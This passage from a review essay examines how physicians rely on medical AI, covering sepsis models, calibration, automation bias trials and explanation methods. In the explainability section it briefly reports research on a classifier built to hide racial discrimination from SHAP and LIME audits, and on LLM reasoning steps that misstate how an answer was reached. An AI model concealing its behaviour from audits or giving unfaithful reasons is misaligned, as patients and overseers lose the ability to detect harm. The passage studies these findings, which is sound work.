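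Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Patients who had used it also found communication easier, though they knew which group they were in.

Tao and colleagues then checked whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They took 876 clinical notes and trained a program to tell those of PreA patients from the rest, but it did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examinations, diagnoses, tests ordered or treatments. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

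That conclusion is too strong. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them from copying it into their notes, so the notes were unlikely to show copying. Many notes also had blank sections. And the program looked for systematic differences between groups, which might not appear if the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have concluded anyway. Reports and notes rarely disagreed where the researchers could compare them. The two matched for 67% of diagnoses, and most of the remaining notes contained no diagnosis.

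The specialists' own answers also suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of these 72 named the suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which is long enough to pick up an idea or confirm a first impression, but not to weigh the evidence for three diagnoses. The trial did not independently establish which diagnoses were correct, so it cannot show whether any influence was good or bad.

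### What clinicians say they want

Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about OxSys, a system that was still in development. OxSys combines the risk factors of a woman in labour with a recording of her contractions and the baby's heartbeat to estimate whether the baby is in danger. Its developers had used data from 60,000 births.

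The interviewees wanted the AI to be accurate and fast, to take the whole patient into account and to improve results for mothers and babies. Most did not care whether a university or a company made it, as long as it worked. They wanted to know how the developers had tested it. One midwife asked about the size and type of the population, and an obstetrician wanted its sensitivity, specificity and margin of error. They planned to judge for themselves whether the evidence applied to their patients.

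Dlugatch and colleagues describe this attitude as relying on a system without trusting it the way one trusts a person. The clinicians would accept that an output was probably correct, but they regarded themselves as the authorities and expected to answer for the decision. One obstetrician pointed out that nobody could tell a court, "Oh the computer told me it's okay."

These answers fit Blackman and Veerapen's position better than Funer's, because the interviewees asked mainly for evidence about the system and seldom for the reasons behind a particular output. But none of them had used the system, whereas the lung radiologists, who had used theirs for years, did want to know why it circled one spot and not another. Dlugatch and colleagues recruited only 13 people, as part of the project developing OxSys, and they acknowledge that clinicians' attitudes may change once such tools are in place.

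In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of software that recommends drugs and doses, and asked them to think aloud about how they would use it. The physicians tried to work out what the software could not know and deal with that themselves, rather than simply accept or reject its recommendations. One observed that the best drug on paper might have to be taken three times a day, which would not suit a patient with early dementia, and that another patient might have no car to get to the pharmacy. Another said he might well end up choosing the recommended drug, but only after going through the patient's other illnesses himself.

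In this sixth way of using an output, the physician treats it as a starting point and adds what the data left out. Funer hoped physicians would do this. A mock-up cannot show whether they would keep doing so at the end of a long shift, and one of the physicians worried that she would come to rely on the tool and stop looking at the patient.

Several physicians in Mansi and colleagues' study said they would avoid an AI tool's outputs because of legal worries. When the physicians prescribe a dangerous drug, their record system already shows a safety warning, and the click they must make to confirm that they have read it becomes part of the medical record. They did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way, or whether a lawyer could use their feedback on a bad recommendation against them. Grote and Berens had suggested that a clinician might defer to an algorithm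 to protect herself, but a physician with the same motive can also decide not to look at its recommendations.

### Why one physician can do both

A physician can trust AI too much in one case and too little in another, though some of the radiologists who read scans for clots may consistently do one or the other.

Using a system for confirmation can lead a physician to both overuse and underuse it. A lung radiologist in Lebovitz and colleagues' study said that if neither she nor the tool saw a nodule, "we're good". Yet her colleagues knew that scans show nodules behind a rib poorly. The tool reads the same scan she does, so its agreement is weak evidence that no nodule is there. If she also dismissed a nodule that the tool had correctly circled because it contradicted her own reading, she would be overusing the tool in one case and underusing it in the other.

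Another cause is that physicians can check some outputs more easily than others. A radiologist with time and a detailed CT scan can check a circle on the scan against what she sees. When she is rushed or has little to examine, she has no good way to tell whether a surprising output is correct, and may fall back on a habit of dismissing outputs, as in the breast department, or of accepting them. Her confidence also matters, since she may keep a diagnosis she feels sure of even when the system is right, and accept a wrong output when a case puzzles her.

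Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A hospital can easily miss a physician's failure to do this if it only counts how often she accepts the system's results. Suppose she sees 100 outputs, of which 90 are correct, and she rejects nine of the correct ones and accepts five of the ten errors. Her acceptance rate is 86%, which looks sensible for a system that is right 90% of the time, but she has made 14 mistakes, four more than if she had accepted everything. If the hospital urged her to trust the system more, she might accept some of the nine correct outputs, but she would probably also accept some of the errors that she now catches.

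## How can accurate-looking output make physicians too certain?

A physician who accepts a wrong output may have unwarranted confidence, meaning more confidence in a conclusion about a patient than the available evidence supports. Funer warned that high accuracy figures can lead to this false certainty. It can happen when the physician misreads a correct figure or when the figure itself is wrong.

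### What 90% means for one patient

Suppose a system flags 90% of people who have a disease and clears 90% of people who do not. A physician who sees a positive result might conclude that her patient has a 90% chance of being ill. But what she needs to know is the predictive value, the share of patients with a given result for whom that result is correct, and this depends on how common the disease is. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

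| | 2% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the system flags | 18 of 20 | 270 of 300 |
| Healthy patients whom it flags | 98 of 980 | 70 of 700 |
| Positive results that are correct | 18 of 116 (16%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Negative results that are correct | 882 of 884 (99.8%) | 630 of 660 (95%) |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients in both columns. With *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula for a positive result is:

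predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In the earlier lung scan example, half of the patients had cancer. At that prevalence, the system's positive results are right 90% of the time, so the physician's shortcut gives the correct answer. The shortcut fails badly when she uses the same system to screen people who are mostly healthy. There, a positive result raises the chance of disease from 2% to 16%, which may well justify another test but would not justify telling the patient that he is ill.

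She also has to decide which group's disease rate to use for her patient. If the disease affects 2% of her clinic's patients but 10% of those with his symptoms, the predictive value for him is 50%, not 16%. She often knows these rates only roughly, and when a disease is rare, a small error in the rate changes the predictive value a great deal.

Toma and Yusupov discuss a similar case, a pneumonia classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. They accept that such a system can estimate the probability that a particular patient has pneumonia, but they deny that population statistics can justify certainty about that patient. They are right, though the same limit applies to blood tests. Physicians treat people on the basis of probabilities every day, but it is a mistake to treat a probability of 79% as a certain diagnosis.

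### When a stated 80% is not 80%

Many systems display a probability for each patient. A physician can rely on that number only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If 100 patients each receive an estimate of 80% and about 80 of them turn out to have the disease, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 have it, the system is overconfident, and a physician who believes its estimates will be too certain that these patients have the disease.

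A system can be good at telling ill patients from healthy ones and still be badly calibrated. A program that doubled every patient's true risk would report a 10% risk as 20% and a 30% risk as 60%, but it would still rank the patients in the right order. Researchers often summarise ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Doubling everyone's risk leaves the AUC unchanged, so a manufacturer could honestly report an excellent AUC for a system whose percentages are twice as high as they should be. Conversely, a program that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to treat.

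A system can also lose its calibration when a hospital adopts it from somewhere else. Suppose developers trained the system in the table at a clinic where 30% of patients had the disease, and it learned to display 79% beside every positive result. At a clinic where 2% have the disease, it would still display 79% until somebody adjusted it, although only 16% of patients with positive results would be ill.

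A large language model (LLM) calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. This probability need not match the probability that a diagnosis is right. If an LLM's output includes the claim that it is "90% sure", that number is generated in the same way as the rest of the text. To find out whether it is accurate, researchers have to collect many such statements and count how often the diagnoses were correct.

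There is little evidence on how medical LLMs do in such a count. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write that LLMs assign high confidence to their outputs regardless of clinical accuracy and tend to settle on a diagnosis too early. They give no figures for the claim about confidence, so it is a reason to check a model's stated certainty but doesn't establish how misleading that certainty is.

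Toma and Yusupov describe an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which five leading models of late 2025 interpreted the same head CT scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed in the brain, which needs very different treatment. When the models graded one another's answers, one described a recent stroke with swelling and another described an old stroke with shrunken tissue. A physician who had consulted only one of the five would have seen no sign of this disagreement. The experiment used only one scan, and newer models have since replaced those five, so it cannot show how often such conflicts occur.

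### Accuracy in another hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a medical AI system performing poorly outside its developers' tests. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment with fluids and antibiotics improves patients' chances of survival. Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, built the model to raise an alert when it calculates a high risk of sepsis.

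*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals were using the sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

These figures imply that about 7% of all the patients had sepsis. An alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%, so a physician would have had almost no reason to feel reassured when there was no alert. She would also have had trouble discovering this, because she could notice false alarms but nothing on her screen marked the two thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at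 a time and cannot judge from them how a model performs across a population.

The model did worse at some hospitals than at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first version, which range from worse than guessing to fairly good at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A physician would therefore learn little about how the model performs at her own hospital from a good or bad result at another.

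The first version of Epic's sepsis model was fairly simple, a regression with fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Even a model simple enough to follow can perform poorly in a new setting. Epic released a second version in November 2022 that combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, up from 0.63 in the earlier test. But the model's performance varied widely between institutions, its predictive value was low, and it produced many alerts. Because sepsis is uncommon, a model can rank most patients correctly and still raise more false alarms than true ones, as the system in the first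 column of the table did. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

AI models in radiology have the same problem as sepsis models. Toma and Yusupov cite a systematic review in which most radiology algorithms lost at least some accuracy when researchers tested them on outside data. Some programs meant to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on irrelevant features of the images and failed at new hospitals. In another case, classifiers trained on wrist X-rays from people of all ages wrongly flagged many healthy children, whose bones have growth plates that adults' bones lack. Without a warning, the output for a child looks just like the output for an adult. Toma and Yusupov suggest adding a second program that warns the physician when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

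### What a single figure leaves out

Even an accurate and well-calibrated figure depends on choices a physician may not see. One is the label, the answer developers treat as correct when they train and test a system. Experts have defined sepsis in several ways, and Epic trained the second version of its sepsis model on a consensus definition called Sepsis-3. The same alert can count as correct under one definition and as a false alarm under another. "Sepsis risk: 40%" is a prediction that a patient's record will meet a particular set of criteria, although it looks like a statement about his body.

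The label a program is trained to predict can also differ from what the physician thinks it measures. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted how much money each patient's care would cost and treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients scores that were too low. In a simulation on data from 49,618 patients, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, but a physician who read its score as a measure of illness would have been misled even if she knew exactly how accurate it was.

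Someone also has to choose the risk level at which a system raises an alert. If one hospital sets the threshold at 10% and another at 15%, a patient with a 12% risk will be labelled "high risk" at the first but not at the second. The lower threshold catches more ill patients but also produces more false alarms. As *Transforming sepsis management* explains, measures such as sensitivity and predictive value matter most at the thresholds hospitals use. A physician who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell whether her patient's risk is just above the threshold or far above it.

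The way researchers count successes can also make physicians too certain. A sepsis model may update its score many times during a hospital stay. If researchers take each patient's highest score, a single alert can be enough for a patient to count as detected, even if his other 50 scores were low. A physician who checks the score once would probably see one of the low ones, and the published sensitivity would make it look more reassuring than it is.

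A figure may also not show how much information went into it. Two patients might both receive a risk of 12%, one after a full set of blood tests and the other with half of the results missing, though the first estimate is better supported. Some of the information may also have come from the physician herself. The second Epic model uses the drugs a patient has been given as an input. If she has already started antibiotics because she suspects sepsis, the score may rise partly for that reason, and she could mistake the increase for independent support for her suspicion.

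An LLM can give a fluent answer such as "This presentation is most consistent with sepsis" without mentioning a definition, a threshold or a missing test unless the physician asks. Sánchez thinks it plausible that such assured language conveys more confidence than the output justifies, but he found no study that had tested this directly.

### Following wrong advice

A physician may also accept a recommendation without thinking about any of these figures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, and several have since tested physicians for it by giving them advice the researchers knew was false.

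In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms each and give every one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps physicians decide what to do next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. To build the radiologists' trust, the researchers made the suggestions correct for the first ten mammograms. They then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the other 40.

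Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the advice was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it contained only five people.

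Experience seems to have helped, though even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. The radiologists did not always follow the advice, since they also gave the wrong rating in about a fifth of cases where it was correct. The interface could also display a heat map, so some explanation was available.

The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. This gap is important because the difference between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the drop was about 20 points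 and the rise about 40.

A smaller experiment on brain scans did include a reading without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, and rated how suspicious each scan was. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable. When an AI system wrongly marked an aneurysm on each scan, they rated only 7 of 30 as unremarkable. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The wrong advice changed the inexperienced readers' judgement, but nine readers are too few to show that experience gives full protection.

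A system can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result still gives some reason to worry about the lung radiologist who felt "good" when neither she nor the tool saw a nodule.

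It is not clear how much of this has to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. People may find it hard to set aside advice from any source that seems competent.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for the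 other group.

The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians with flawed recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right in fewer cases, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research.

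These physicians could choose whether to use the model, and their course had warned them that it makes mistakes. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial did not include any, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without an LLM, so some of the difference may exist because correct answers helped the control group, as with Dratsch and colleagues' mammograms.

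*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a better comparison. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and showed the physician possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant generated suggestions but did not show them to the physician.

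After adjustment, the physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of these (56.9%) the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

Physicians' diagnoses matched the wrong advice they saw 57% of the time, but not all of those matches can be attributed to the advice. In the consultations where the LLM's suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47, and the physician's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40.4%). Some cases are misleading enough that a physician and an LLM make the same error independently. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are compatible with a large effect of wrong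 advice and also with none. Cusacovich and colleagues call this a possible sign of overreliance, which seems right.

An exploratory analysis suggests the same. The assistant greatly improved accuracy in the most difficult quarter of cases, but in the easiest quarter physicians were about eight percentage points less accurate with it. The suggestions may have led them away from diagnoses they would have reached on their own. The researchers defined difficulty by how often unaided physicians had failed, which tends to exaggerate such a pattern because some failures and successes were due to chance. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, though the adjudicators marking the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

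The hidden suggestions also reveal a weakness in how other researchers measure automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, classified a response as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That rule also counts residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI. If the residents' own mistakes matched the AI's as often as in the Spanish study, most of the apparent bias would be coincidence.

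Liu and colleagues describe a clearer result from a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI. This fits the aneurysm study and suggests that wrong advice does harm beyond the loss of correct help.

### Agreement and confidence

Most of these experiments measured what physicians concluded, and only a few measured how sure they were. A physician might adopt an LLM's wrong diagnosis as her best guess but remain doubtful enough to order a test that exposes the mistake. Another might reach a wrong diagnosis alone, become certain of it when the LLM agrees, and skip the test. A study that measured only diagnoses would record no effect on the second physician, because her diagnosis did not change.

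*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on a study in which radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI system's output, and could then revise their rating, their confidence or both. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

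The study suggests that these confidence-only changes may reflect "passive reassurance", because the residents became surer without finding anything new in the image. That is plausible, but as with the lung scans, agreement from an accurate system can justify some extra confidence. To show that the increase was unwarranted, researchers would have to compare the residents' confidence with how often they were right. They could do this as they would for an AI system, by taking the cases in which residents said they were 90% sure and counting how many they got right.

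| Study | What the researchers measured | Compared with no advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correctness of ratings, and separately the readers' confidence in them | No |
| Brain aneurysm experiment | How suspicious readers found each scan | Yes |
| Residents reading mammograms | Ratings, confidence and reasons for changing them | Yes, with their own first reading |
| Trial in Pakistan | Quality of reasoning and correctness of diagnoses | No, only with correct advice |
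| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correctness of diagnoses and agreement with wrong suggestions | Yes |

The most often quoted accuracy results, from the mammography experiment and the trial in Pakistan, are evidence that wrong advice is associated with wrong conclusions. They fit Funer's worry about false certainty, but they would be the same if the physicians had been unsure and followed the advice for lack of anything better.

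### From simulations to practice

In simulations, researchers know the right answer and can give wrong advice without harming anyone, but conditions differ from those in a clinic. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the advice was wrong for 30% of the 40 test mammograms, far more often than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use. If a radiologist follows half of all wrong suggestions, a system that is wrong about 300 of 1,000 patients leads her to make 150 mistakes, and one that is wrong about 30 leads her to make 15. But when errors are rare, she has fewer chances to learn that the system makes them, so she might check less and follow 80% of the wrong suggestions, making 24 mistakes. An experiment with a high error rate cannot show whether 15 or 24 is closer to what would happen in her department.

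Other differences between the simulations and practice could bias the results in either direction. A physician who reads a written case cannot examine the patient again, order a scan or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong suggestion. The Spanish physicians also had to work without reference books or websites. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and they are not finishing a night shift with a full waiting room. Their mistakes have no consequences, which may make them less careful than with real patients. None of the simulations followed physicians for months to see whether they learned which kinds of output to doubt.

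Some evidence comes from ordinary care, though it concerns an older technology. Electrocardiogram machines, which record a trace of the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a suggested diagnosis on the trace. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of traces on which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. Those drugs can cause serious bleeding. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the printed diagnosis convinced clinicians or they never looked closely at the trace.

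## Do explanations help physicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones?

Researchers in explainable AI build systems that give explanations along with their outputs, in the hope that the explanations will help people catch mistakes. For example, a clinician who sees a wrong diagnosis printed on a heart trace might catch the error if she could see why the machine printed it.

An explanation can raise a physician's average accuracy without helping her to catch mistakes. If it simply makes her more willing to accept recommendations, and the system is usually right, she will be right more often too. Researchers therefore need to look separately at the cases in which the system was right and those in which it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases that the system gets right, an explanation affects her overall accuracy as follows:

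change in accuracy = *p* × (change when the system is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation raises a physician's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the system is right and lowers it by 10 points when the system is wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, her overall accuracy rises by 3.5 points, even though the explanation has only made her more likely to accept the system's recommendations. To help her tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the explanation would have to improve her accuracy on one kind without a matching loss on the other.

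### How explanations are made

Grad-CAM, a common way to make heat maps, works on networks that scan an image for patterns. A late layer of such a network contains many maps, each recording where in the image one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "cancer" would change if the values in a map rose slightly, and averages these changes to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

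heat map = positive part of (weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …)

Software stretches the result over the original image and colours the highest values red. The physician learns roughly where the patterns that raised the score were, but not what they were. A red patch over a spot in the lung could reflect the spot's spiky edge or grain left by the scanner. According to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, Grad-CAM may mark broad regions, while other kinds of heat map are often noisy and can change substantially after a small change to the image. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same heat map, which mostly traced the edges in the picture.

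Feature rankings are more common when the input is a patient's record. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a review of AI for eye scans, describes rankings of inputs such as age, blood pressure and the density of blood vessels in the retina. Many rankings use SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of sight loss for the average patient. For one patient, including only his high eye pressure raises the prediction to 30%, including only his age raises it to 20%, and including both raises it to 50%. Pressure therefore adds 20 points if it is included before age and 30 if it is included after, and SHAP assigns it the average, 25. The same calculation gives age 15 points, and the two add up to the 40-point difference between this patient and the average.

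These numbers describe the model's behaviour, so "pressure: +25" does not mean that lowering the patient's eye pressure would cut his risk by 25 points. To work out what the model would predict from age alone, SHAP fills in eye pressures from other people, which can produce combinations that no real patient has. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a program that discriminated by race on real records but used harmless features on the artificial records that SHAP and LIME create, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

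An LLM writes its reasons like any other text, basing each word on those before it. If it is asked to reason step by step before answering, known as chain of thought, the steps become part of the text that the answer is based on, so they can influence the answer and often make it more accurate. But studies cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found that the steps do not always reflect the process that produced the answer. If a physician mentions that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, an LLM might choose pneumonia because of that remark but give findings on the X-ray as its reasons. Users often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model.

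### The hope and the objection

*A Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2023) calls for proof that a well-performing algorithm recognises the correct region of an image and does not overemphasise insignificant findings. A heat map can sometimes show that an algorithm has used the wrong region. If the red patch covers a label in the corner of an X-ray, the physician has a good reason to distrust the output. A ranking could similarly have revealed that the pneumonia model linked asthma to lower risk, but the physician would still have had to work out that this was because patients with asthma received intensive care.

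Clinicians generally like explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians found the AI more useful, and felt more confident, when they saw which features affected its recommendations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports a similar effect on dermatologists. But greater trust is a benefit only when the recommendation is right.

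Most research has not measured whether explanations help physicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found positive effects on clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and on decision-making in 23 of 34. Only six studies measured safety. Two found positive effects, two found negative effects, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In another study the review describes, how well clinicians understood explanations often differed from how well they thought they did.

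Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They discussed a heat map that marked part of a chest X-ray as important for diagnosing pneumonia. The marked area contained cloudy lung tissue, which a radiologist would consider relevant, but also part of the outline of the heart. The heat map could not show which of these the network had used, or whether it had used some texture that no human would notice. People tend to assume that the network relied on whatever they would have relied on.

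Ghassemi and colleagues added that an explanation is an approximation with its own errors, and that developers rarely test how often it is wrong. A physician who doubts an output and consults its explanation must therefore judge the reliability of both. They concluded that explanations cannot yet justify decisions about individual patients and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. They still considered explanations useful for developing and auditing AI systems, where people can look for patterns across thousands of cases.

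### A heat map that showed the fault

If Ghassemi and colleagues are right, a heat map will often look reasonable when the system is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested an easier situation, in which the heat map showed that something was wrong. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of people with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI predictions shown to them came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

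Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The drop was about two points smaller with heat maps, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

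The models and heat maps are now dated, but the result is still evidence against the idea that clinicians will recognise a flawed system once they see what it responds to. Many of the clinicians may have only glanced at the heat maps, or not known what a suspicious one looks like.

### Radiologists reading an LLM's reasons

Written reasons are easier to read than heat maps, and a physician can compare them with the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

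The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI and 7.2 points over the group that saw an unexplained diagnosis. The five-item list gave no clear benefit over working without AI.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning agreed with the diagnosis 91% to 94% of the time, depending on whether the reasoning was also correct. They agreed 81% to 90% of the time when they saw the diagnosis without an explanation, and 75% to 88% of the time when it came first in a list of diagnoses. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists agreed with it 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw no explanation. If they saw a list, they agreed with a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time.

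Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Compared with an unexplained diagnosis, the reasoning led radiologists to accept more correct answers and reject about as many wrong ones, which is still an improvement.

Some of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave an unexplained diagnosis. This difference could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage of reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the advice. It disappeared when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got either right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases in which advice could make a difference.

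The poor result for lists is surprising, because physicians are taught to consider several diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis listed was wrong, the right one appeared lower in the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other diagnoses. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, and radiologists may have made the same mistakes on those seven cases anyway. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group, so the radiologists could have improved their scores by copying its answers.

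### Rankings and scorecards for glaucoma

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often before a patient notices anything, and optometrists have to decide who needs to see a specialist urgently. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked 87 optometrists to make these decisions with and without AI. The AI used routine eye data to predict which patients would need surgery. The optometrists saw its prediction with no explanation, with a ranking of the features behind it, or as the result of an interpretable scorecard. A journal published the study in 2025 as *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*.

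The optometrists were right 50.8% of the time without AI and 59.9% of the time with it. They rejected the AI's advice more often when it came without an explanation. The AI alone was more accurate than the optometrists were with its help, so they must have rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones. An explanation that increased agreement could therefore raise their accuracy.

The optometrists also caught fewer errors when they were given an explanation. When the advice was wrong, 77% followed it without an explanation, 85% with the scorecard and 92% with the feature ranking. Each condition included only one wrong recommendation, so a peculiarity of that case could explain part of the difference. Still, there was no sign that either explanation helped the optometrists notice the mistake. They may have lacked the knowledge to use the explanations, since without AI they did little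 better than chance on this task.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

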